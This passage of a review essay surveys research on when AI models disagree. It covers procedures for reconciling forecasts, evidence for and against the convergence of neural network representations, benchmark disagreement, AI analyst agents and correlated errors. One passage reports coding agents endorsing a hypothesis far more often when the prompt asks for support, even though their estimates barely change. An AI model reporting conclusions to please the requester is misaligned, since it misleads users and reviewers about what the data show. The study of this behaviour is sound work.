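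Behzad and colleagues have extended Reconcile to estimates of a treatment's effect, which is closer to what A and B disagree about. In tests on two datasets, the extended method ended within 18 rounds and removed nearly all disagreement. However, it assumes that every type of case had some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. That assumption fails if people have cancelled every earlier project of this type.

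### When reconciling makes decisions worse

Even if A accepted the correction to 2%, A and B would still give opposite advice. They would be only 1.2 points apart, close enough for Reconcile to stop, but on different sides of the 1% threshold. Du and colleagues show that reconciling probabilities can also make decisions worse. Suppose two cases are equally common, and people should act if the probability of an event is above 50%:

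| Case | What happens | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | The event never occurs | 40% | 60% |
| Case 2 | The event always occurs | 20% | 40% |

Model 1 leads to the right decision in Case 1 and the wrong one in Case 2. Model 2 leads to the wrong decision in both. Their Brier scores are 0.40 and 0.36.

Model 2's forecasts are higher in both cases, so Reconcile puts the cases in one group. The event occurs half the time in that group, which matches Model 2's average forecast of 50% but not Model 1's of 30%. Reconcile therefore adds 20 points to Model 1's forecasts, which makes them identical to Model 2's. Model 1's Brier score improves from 0.40 to 0.36, but it now leads to the wrong decision every time. The same would happen if the models were two points apart instead of 20, as long as ε was small enough for this to count as a disagreement.

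The example is contrived, because both models assign the higher probability to the event that never occurs, and both have worse Brier scores than a model that always predicts 50%. But it shows that a correction can be right on average for a group and still move individual forecasts across a threshold in the wrong direction.

Du and colleagues propose a different procedure, ReDCal, which starts from disagreements about actions. It works as follows:

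1. Find the cases where the models recommend different actions and at least one model implies that the choice matters by more than a set margin.
2. Compare the actual difference in average cost between the two actions with the difference each model implies. Correct the average forecast of the model that is further off.
3. Divide these cases by the action that the corrected model now recommends. Adjust its forecasts until their average matches the outcomes for each action.

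The third step makes the model's estimates of the loss from following its advice approximately right. Du and colleagues show that this step isn't enough by itself, because two models can both pass such a check and still recommend different actions in many cases.

In the two-case example, the models lead to different actions only in Case 1. The event never occurs there, so Model 2's prediction of 60% is further off than Model 1's 40%, and ReDCal lowers Model 2's prediction to 0. Model 2 then leads to the right decision in Case 1. Both models' predictions for Case 2 are still wrong, but they lead to the same action, so the procedure stops.

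Du and colleagues prove that ReDCal lowers the Brier scores and leaves few cases where the models recommend different actions and the expected difference between those actions exceeds the margin. Decisions can get slightly worse, but users can limit the decline to as small an amount as they like. A low threshold requires a small margin. If the project's two costs are scaled to add up to 1, A's estimate of 2% implies that stopping is better by only 0.01, so ReDCal would ignore the disagreement with B unless the margin was below 0.01.

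Experiments compared ReDCal with Reconcile on two image classifiers, using random losses for ten possible actions, and on two networks that identify skin diseases with about 88% accuracy, where the decision was whether to treat the patient. On images that the procedures had not used, ReDCal reduced the loss from decisions more than Reconcile did, and Reconcile sometimes increased it. Reconcile improved the Brier score more. Because the losses were partly or wholly random, these tests don't show how often Reconcile would harm real decisions. But they show that the procedure with the better Brier score can produce worse decisions outside contrived examples.

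### Models that agree without a procedure

Independently trained models may agree closely enough that nobody needs to reconcile them. Eaton and colleagues extend their result about combined models, described earlier, to neural networks. The average of two networks of size n is a network of size 2n, so by the midpoint identity, the two networks can disagree a lot only if doubling their size would allow a large improvement.

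If both networks are as accurate as any network of their size can be, the average squared gap between their predictions is again at most four times the improvement from doubling the network size. For example, if doubling would lower the best possible squared error from 0.120 to 0.119, the average squared gap is at most 0.004, which corresponds to a typical difference of about six percentage points. Eaton and colleagues prove similar results for decision trees that predict numbers, and for gradient boosting, which builds a model by repeatedly adding small corrections. They suggest their results may help explain why large language models agree as much as they do.

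How quickly agreement improves with network size depends on the task. In studies of large networks, the avoidable part of the error typically shrinks as a power of the network's size, with an exponent between 0.05 and 0.5. Making the networks 100 times larger cuts the limit on their disagreement by 90% if the exponent is 0.5, but by only about 21% if it is 0.05.

The result also assumes that both networks learn from the same kind of data and that training finds nearly the best network of a given size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Like the earlier limits based on average error, it still allows large disagreements on a few questions.

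## Do neural networks come to represent the world in the same way?

If A and B are neural networks, people can compare how they encode their inputs as well as what they answer. Two networks that encode soil, concrete and heavy loads in the same way might seem more likely to agree about a project that nobody has tried. Researchers have measured how similar such encodings are, and whether they become more similar as networks improve.

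### How to compare two representations

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers that represents the input. The numbers in two networks aren't directly comparable, because the lists may have different lengths and hold the same information in different places. Researchers therefore compare how similar different inputs are to one another within each network. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two people who see colors differently. What looks red to one may look green to the other, but their representations still match if both find red closer to purple than to green.

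One measure is neighbor overlap. For each input, researchers find the k nearest other inputs in each network's representation and calculate the share that appears in both sets. The score is the average share across all inputs.

For example, suppose two networks represent each of five pictures by a single number. Network 1 puts the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the horse at 3, the car at 10 and the truck at 12. Network 2 swaps the cat and the horse. With k = 2, the neighbors are:

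| Picture | Nearest two in Network 1 | Nearest two in Network 2 | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, horse | dog, horse | 1 |
| Dog | cat, horse | horse, cat | 1 |
| Horse | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Car | truck, horse | truck, cat | 1/2 |
| Truck | car, horse | car, cat | 1/2 |

The neighbor overlap is 4/5, or 0.8, but randomly shuffling the pictures in one network would still give an expected overlap of 0.5. The formula for this expected overlap is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbors compared for each input and n is the number of inputs.

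Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, also takes account of how similar the inputs are. For each network, researchers subtract the average representation and then make a table of the similarity between every two inputs. The similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. CKA compares the two tables:

CKA = (sum of products of matching entries) / √(sum of squares in table 1 × sum of squares in table 2).

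CKA is 1 when the tables are proportional to each other. When each representation is a single number, it equals the squared correlation between the two networks' numbers, which is 0.85 in the example. Random shuffling would give 0.25 on average.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. The idea resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that minds converge as they get better at prediction, because there is only one reality to predict.

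Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model represented the images and a language model represented the captions. The test measured how many of each input's ten nearest neighbors the two models shared. This overlap was higher for language models that performed better, but it was still low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one typical pair of models, which means they shared about 1.4 of the ten neighbors on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues also tried CKA, another similarity measure, but found only a very weak trend.

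"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities. Larger networks are more likely to get close to the best representation. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may grow with size.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested whether training networks on the same task makes their representations more similar. They trained several networks of the same design to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, such as a maze. Each network received its images through a different ready-made vision model. Most of those vision models were transformers, the design behind most language models, and the networks that used them generally came to share more neighbors with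 a reference network during training. The network that used a ResNet, an older design, did not. It also planned worst in four of the five environments, so it may have remained different because it had learned less.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose another explanation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They suggest that a network represents an object approximately by adding up a vector for each of its attributes, and that these attributes are what different networks have in common. They extracted attribute-like features from vision and language models and found that these often matched across models better than the original representations did.

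They also found that language models and text-embedding models matched better on common English words than on rare ones. They attribute the weaker match on rare words to noise from having few training examples. If this pattern extends beyond single words, A's and B's representations will probably match least on unfamiliar subjects, such as a new type of project.

### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even if their representations have nothing to do with each other. One reason is that they use longer lists of numbers. After random shuffling, the expected CKA is

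√(D1 × D2) / (n − 1),

where D1 and D2 are the networks' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which their representations vary substantially. With 1,024 inputs, two networks with effective dimensions of 256 would have an expected CKA of 0.25 by chance, and two with 512 would have 0.50. Neighbor overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level depends only on k and n.

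Larger networks also have more layers. Researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one produces 768 scores, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 100.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions many times and find the highest score each time. They choose a threshold, c, that at most 5% of these highest scores exceed. The corrected score is (score − c)/(1 − c), or zero if the original score is below c.

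They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance, which compares the overall shapes of two sets of representations, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall layout.

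Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a trend. The layers with the highest chance score tend to set the threshold, and they may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small model has a CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one has a CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25. Their corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so the larger model now appears less similar.

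Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models. Correcting the highest CKA score changed the correlation from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1, from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. When they compared fixed layers instead, either halfway through the networks or at the end, the correlation kept its direction after correction in all four families.

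This is a good reason to doubt that the correction has refuted convergence of the overall layout, but it doesn't show that convergence occurs. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few to rule out chance. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the data. The neighbor trend remains after the correction for chance, but with a simpler, also reasonable method of scaling the representations, the BLOOMZ trend halfway through the networks reversed for both measures, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbor overlap.

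### Coarse and fine agreement

In a collection of only 1,024 images, an input's nearest neighbors may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car might have other vehicles as its neighbors in both networks only because the collection contains nothing closer. In a collection of millions, its neighbors in a vision model might be cars photographed from the same angle, while its neighbors in a language model might be captions about the same make of car. Both sets of neighbors are sensible, but they don't overlap.

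Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the collection to 15 million images and captions. Neighbor overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. For pairs of vision models or pairs of language models, it stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language models was also stable when k grew with the collection to always cover the nearest 1% of inputs. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree about broad categories but organize the details differently.

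Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to a change of scale, since an input's ten nearest neighbors lie much closer to it in a larger collection. This explanation is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion. When Shi and colleagues increased the collection from 256 to 16,384 images, overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while overlap between language models that differed only in their random starting values hardly changed. A larger collection therefore exposes differences in detail where they exist, rather than lowering the score for every pair.

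Incomplete captions explain only part of these differences. Koepke and colleagues wrote longer captions for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with labeled categories. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Even then, vision and language models reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models on a measure that compares how two models rank all the distances between inputs. On CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between inputs, they reached 83% to 92%.

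The trend with capability has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues ran the original test on 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured capability with four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the trend from the 2024 study predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the average of those models' overlap did. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to predicting ordinary text. The test used the same vision models throughout, so better ones might still allow further convergence.

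Two networks can also give an item the same neighbors but place them at different distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by giving each shared neighbor less weight the more its distance differed between the two networks. Under a moderate rule, a 10% difference in distance reduced a neighbor's weight to 39%, and the average similarity score across 204 pairs of models fell to 39% of its original level. Under a stricter rule, a 1% difference reduced the weight to 37%, and the average score fell to about 6% of its original level. A fall was expected, since stricter rules can only lower scores, but the increase in similarity with capability also flattened out, which suggests that distances converge much less than neighbors do.

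You and colleagues also argue that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods. They compared models' minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the smallest possible total length of links. The trees overlapped more as models became more capable, much as nearest neighbors did. However, Shi and colleagues point out that such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor. In their tests, these nearest-neighbor links made up about 88% of the links that two models' trees shared.

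The five pictures illustrate the problem. Both trees link the cat to the dog, the dog to the horse and the car to the truck, and all three of these links join nearest neighbors. Each tree's fourth link, the only one between animals and vehicles, joins the car to the horse in Network 1 and to the cat in Network 2.

### Nearly identical outputs, different representations

If two networks gave the same answers to everything, we might expect their representations to match. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, examine this for a large class of networks that includes many language models and image classifiers. Such a network gives each input x a vector f(x) and each possible answer y a vector g(y). The probability of y is proportional to

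exp(f(x) · g(y)),

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. For a language model, the answers are the possible next pieces of text.

Earlier work proved that if two of these networks give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors point in enough different directions, then some linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch, turns one network's representations into the other's. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this need not hold when the probabilities are only nearly the same.

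To see why, imagine six answers whose vectors all have length ρ and are evenly spaced around a circle. Each input's vector has length 1 and points at the right answer. The answers on either side are 60 degrees away, so the network gives each of them e^(−ρ/2) times the probability it gives the right answer. We can build a second network by rearranging the answers around the circle and moving each input's vector along with its answer. In the first network "truck" might be next to "car" and "ship", and in the second next to "car" and "horse".

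Both networks give the right answer the same probability and differ only in how they divide the remainder among the wrong answers. As ρ grows, that remainder shrinks towards zero, and so does the difference between the networks' outputs. At ρ = 18 it is about 0.025%. But the inputs' vectors don't depend on ρ, so the two representations stay just as different.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated a construction of this type. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity between the representations never exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

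They observed a similar rearrangement in image classifiers that they trained on ten categories of pictures. Two classifiers performed about equally well, but one placed trucks between cars and ships while the other placed them between cars and horses. Their representations had a similarity of 0.55. This experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the two classifiers' probabilities differed considerably, with a divergence of about 1.1. The classifiers also represented each picture with only two numbers, far fewer than usual.

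Closeness under a stricter measure of distance between outputs, which Nielsen and colleagues call the log-likelihood variance distance, does guarantee similar representations. For each answer, the measure takes the logarithm of the answer's probability relative to a reference answer's, and scales this by how much it varies across inputs. It then calculates how much the gap between the two networks' scaled values varies across inputs. A similar calculation compares inputs across answers, and the largest variation determines the distance, apart from a small adjustment.

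Because the measure uses logarithms, a difference between 0.01% and 0.0001% counts as much as one between 50% and 0.5%. The two networks in the simulation therefore stayed about 1.3 apart on this measure while their divergence fell almost to zero.

If the distance is at most ε and each representation has M numbers, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε. Dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so this bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). That limit is 0.25 when M is 2 but about 0.0001 when M is 4,000, which is a very demanding standard for a large model. In tests on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations. Still, people who want to infer from their answers that A and B think alike would need to compare the probabilities of unlikely answers very precisely, which ordinary accuracy scores don't do.

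### From a shared representation to a shared answer

Oktar and colleagues distinguish two types of disagreement. Divergence is a difference in judgments, such as credences of 14% and 0.8%, while misalignment is a difference in representations. They argue that neither implies the other.

Early astronomers were misaligned without diverging much. Those who put the earth at the center of the universe and those who put the sun there made similar predictions about where the planets would appear. Both also expected the stars to look the same size all year. The first group thought the stars were always equally far from the earth, and the second thought they were too far away for the earth's movement to matter. Each side took the stars' constant size as support for its own model, although evidence that two theories predict equally well gives no reason to prefer either.

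Oktar and colleagues see a similar risk in training language models on people's ratings of their answers. The training makes the models diverge less from the raters, but it may leave the models' representations very different from people's and make the difference harder to notice.

Two networks can represent the world identically and still disagree about danger. Suppose A and B give every project the same representation, so neighbor overlap and CKA are both 1. Each network then calculates the log odds of danger as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, plus a constant. If B's weights and constant are the negatives of A's, B gives a 10% chance of danger to every project to which A gives 90%. The original disagreement, in which A gives the project 14% and B gives it 0.8%, can arise even if the weights are identical and B's constant is lower by about 3.

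When outcomes are known, training would soon correct a network that used the wrong weights. A shared representation can therefore help two networks reach the same answers when both learn from the same outcomes. But a new type of project has no outcomes to learn from, and measures of similarity between representations don't cover how a network gets from its representation to an answer.

Philosophers face a related problem in deciding what an internal state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a state that usually occurs when someone sees a dog but sometimes occurs when they see a horse in poor light. Correlation alone can't determine whether the state represents a dog or something broader. On one influential view, what it represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren conclude that similar representations don't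 show that networks have discovered the structure of reality. By the same reasoning, A and B could share an internal state that one treats as a sign of danger and the other as a routine detail.

Some evidence suggests that language models differ most in these later steps. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the first point where a simple test of its internal state could predict better than chance whether its answer would be right. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate comparison.

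The models' representations were also more similar on problems that most models got wrong. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Neighbor overlap showed the same pattern, at 0.645 and 0.584. Two larger models with about 70 billion parameters didn't change the result. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest this is because arithmetic has few correct methods, whereas models can answer other questions correctly in different ways.

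Some of this similarity does not come from learning. Untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Their neighbor overlap was also higher, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang attribute the untrained networks' similarity to their shared design and conclude that training made the models less alike.

They also tested whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained to recognize one model's correct answers from its internal state judged other models' answers correctly 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 63% from always guessing the more common result. Removing this information from a model changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of its answers, depending on the problems tested. The method could detect only information with a simple linear form, so the models may share something more useful. But a high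 similarity score is not evidence that two models reason in the same way, and on most of these subjects the score was highest where the models were usually wrong.

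## Do equally accurate AI models give the same answers?

Similar internal representations are weak evidence that two models will give the same answers, so researchers also compare the answers directly. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compares models' answers on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions in 14 subjects) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). When both models in a pair scored above 60%, they still gave different answers to 16–38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17–32% of the GPQA questions, depending on the pair. All the models received the same prompts and answered without random sampling, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the differences.

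Newer models score far higher. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 MMLU-Pro questions, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 85% right. On a set of GPQA questions, the best model got 91%. Two equally accurate models can disagree on at most twice the share of questions that each gets wrong, which is 60% of questions at 70% accuracy, 30% at 85% and 18% at 91%.

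Yang and Wang's disagreement rates are high if people treat the models as interchangeable, but lower than unrelated mistakes would produce. On a question with ten options, as most MMLU-Pro questions have, two models with 70% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would give different answers about 50% of the time. The actual models differed on less than 40% of questions, so they probably shared some of their mistakes.

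In 2020, before today's language models existed, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues used the term "underspecification" for the problem that models with equal test scores can behave very differently. Lockfisch and colleagues explain that the earlier rule of thumb, that two training runs disagree about as often as each is wrong, holds when the runs are calibrated as a group. Suppose 80% of runs answer "yes" to a certain type of question, and "yes" is right 80% of the time. A run is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, and two runs disagree with the same probability. The rule fails if every run makes the same mistake, because the runs are then all wrong but never disagree.

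### When the choice of model changes a finding

Scientists use language models to label large numbers of texts, and Yang and Wang simulated how this can go wrong. In their example, 10,000 patients take either a new antibiotic or an older one, and an AI annotator reads each patient's notes to see whether there was a bad reaction. The true rates of bad reactions are about 30% for the old drug and 50% for the new one, an effect of 1.0 in log odds.

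| Annotator's mistakes | Accuracy | Reaction rates it would report (old drug, new drug) | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabels 15% of notes at random | 85.0% | 36%, 50% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% to the old one | 93.6% | 30%, 38% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% to the old one | 93.8% | 21%, 49% | 1.43 |

The two most accurate annotators give the worst estimates, and their estimates are wrong in opposite directions. They make few mistakes, but most of those mistakes involve patients who took one of the drugs, which distorts the comparison between the drugs.

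Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with eight language models that anyone can download. The first was a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 young pupils in 30 American schools. When people graded the pupils' essays, the estimated effect of the lessons was 0.44. With the models' grades, all eight estimates were positive but smaller, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose grades correlated best with the human ones did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44.

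The second study tested whether Russian state television links officials to good economic news more often than to bad. Based on human labels, it does, by about 24 percentage points. Some models reproduced this result, but two of the eight reversed it. Two models whose estimates had opposite signs gave different labels to 50% of the news items. Larger models might agree more, but the task leaves room for interpretation, since a report can imply that officials deserve credit without saying so.

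### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Language models can now carry out a whole analysis, writing and running their own code, and several 2026 studies gave many such agents the same data. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about a large US stock fund, using every trade from 2015 to 2024. On a hypothesis about trading volume, agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares typically found that it fell by 4.6%. Both can be right, because the share price rose. This choice of measure explained 95% of the variation between the agents' estimates.

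Agents running on different models tended to choose different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one family of measures, while every agent on Claude Opus 4.6 used another. But when the hypothesis left little room for interpretation, even models from different companies agreed. The Claude agents and 35 OpenAI agents both found that the gap between buying and selling prices had shrunk by about 6.2% a year.

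All 150 Claude agents fitted a straight trend line to the data. In an earlier study of similar questions, 58% of human teams had chosen a relative-change method, which none of the agents used. The wording of the instructions may partly explain why none did.

Gao and Xiao also gave the agents written reviews from other agents. Afterward, 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, but their estimates remained about as spread out as before. The agents then read the five top-rated reports, and many copied what they saw. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Since they switched in both directions, they probably weren't learning which measure was better.

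Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, avoided the ambiguity about volume by telling every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. They ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models and three datasets, and an AI auditor removed the invalid ones. The remaining analyses of one question, about television news and political views, still included both positive and negative estimates. Agents told that the hypothesis was implausible supported it 34 to 66 percentage points less often, depending on the dataset, than agents told to search hard for supporting results.

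Two AI agents can get similar estimates from the same data and still report opposite findings. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each analyze survey data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Most of the estimates, like most of those from human teams, were too close to zero to show an effect in either direction. When the instructions asked for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that endorsed it rose from 10% to 90%, but the estimates hardly changed.

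Telling the agents to assume an anti-immigration researcher's point of view did not shift their estimates or conclusions. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that assigned points of view did shift agents' estimates on immigration data, by 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing ideologies. Different prompts or models may explain the conflict. The paper also found that 78% of the agents' reports won approval from a majority of human expert reviewers, so readers can't rely on expert review to decide which of two opposing reports to believe.

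### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong. Across 71 models on one set of questions, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when they came from different companies.

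Whether models give the same answers can matter when many organisations use AI to make similar decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case the models were right to agree.

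Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. All the models answered 31% of the questions correctly, and all of them missed 1.6%. The remaining 67% split them. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (If this is the share that chose the most popular wrong option, the level expected by chance is well above a third. With three wrong options and two models guessing, it is already 67%.)

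A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best one. Voting was therefore much better than picking a model at random, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help because the models fail together is too strong. The vote was less accurate than the best model partly because it gave equal weight to models that scored below 60%.

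Some shared mistakes come from faults in the test. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten hardest questions. Two depended on a document that the models had not received, one on a court ruling from after their training, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Such faults also complicate the finding that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. As models improve, they miss fewer of the fair questions, so faulty questions account for more of the answers still marked wrong. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

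Other shared mistakes are real, and some probably come from shared training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes a test of five models on 59 questions about published texts that were later officially corrected. Most answers matched neither version. Of the 127 that matched one, 45% gave the uncorrected version. All five models repeated the original error on three questions. The right answers to those questions are not in doubt, but three out of 59 is a small share.

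### Testing a correlation between forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. A model's error on each question was its forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The average correlation between pairs of models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models function as "a single oracle with noise".

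The correlation alone doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose two perfect forecasters both give heads a probability of 50% on every toss of a fair coin. Both have an error of −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake.

Each error has two parts: the forecast minus the best available probability, and the best available probability minus the outcome. The second part is the same for every forecaster. The models' Brier scores were between 0.161 and 0.183. If about 0.125 of each score was unavoidable given what the models knew, the second part alone would produce the correlation of 0.77, even if the models' own mistakes were unrelated. The Metaculus community scored 0.084, so much less was unavoidable for people who could follow the news. The models had only their training and a short description of each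 question. Even if the unavoidable part of their scores was as low as 0.084, the correlation between their own mistakes would be about 0.5, rather than 0.77.

The outcomes cancel out when we compare the models' forecasts with each other. Spiro's figures imply that the typical gap between two models' forecasts (the square root of the average squared gap) was between 25 and 29 percentage points. That is a lot of noise for anyone relying on a single model, and easily enough to put two models on opposite sides of a decision threshold.

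The average errors are better evidence of a shared mistake. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. Biases that large over 568 questions are unlikely to be due to chance.

### How models can differ often and still fail together

Suppose two models have error rates p1 and p2, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. As Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain, the share of questions that both get wrong is

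p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2)).

The first term is the overlap we would expect from unrelated errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

Two models can disagree often and still make many of the same mistakes. For example, suppose both models are 70% accurate and ρ is 0.5. They are both wrong on 19.5% of questions, and exactly one is wrong on another 21%. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, they give different answers to about 29% of all questions, in the middle of the range Yang and Wang found on MMLU-Pro. They also give the same wrong answer to about 12% of all questions, compared with 1% if their errors were unrelated and they chose among nine wrong options at random.

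More recent models differ less, but their agreement is still weak evidence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model matched the reference answer 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

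Two such judges with 92% accuracy and a correlation of 0.56 between their errors differ on about 6.5% of pairs and are both wrong on about 4.8%. When they agree, they are wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 8% for one judge alone and under 1% for two judges with unrelated errors. The odds that one judge's verdict is right are 11.5 to 1. Agreement from the second judge raises them to less than 19 to 1, whereas with unrelated errors it would raise them to 132 to 1.

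Agreement between repeated answers from one model can be even less informative. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which an older model, GPT-4.1, answered each GPQA question 50 times. For 77% of questions, at least 80% of the answers were the same, but that majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Combining models from different developers may do little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading from each model's internal state whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal states, that share rose slightly. Correlation accounts for only about half of this shared error, and the rest depends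 on how often each model is wrong.

Combining strong and weak models has a similar drawback. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, which reduced the average correlation from 0.44 to 0.19. A majority vote of all 11 was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for a vote of only the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

People can catch some mistakes that models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the same false claim. The check misses cases where both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because those answers are consistent.

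With more than two models, even knowing every pairwise correlation isn't enough. Chen proves that these correlations don't determine how often all the models are wrong at once. To see this, consider two groups of three models, and four equally common types of question:

| Type of question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models 1 and 2 | All three |
| 2 | Models 1 and 3 | Model 1 only |
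| 3 | Models 2 and 3 | Model 2 only |
| 4 | None | Model 3 only |

In both groups, each model is wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter. In the first group, at least one model is always right. In the second, all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, so no method of choosing among their answers could get those questions right. Voting still works better in the second group, where the majority is right on 75% of questions, compared with 25% in the first group if models that are wrong give the same wrong answer.

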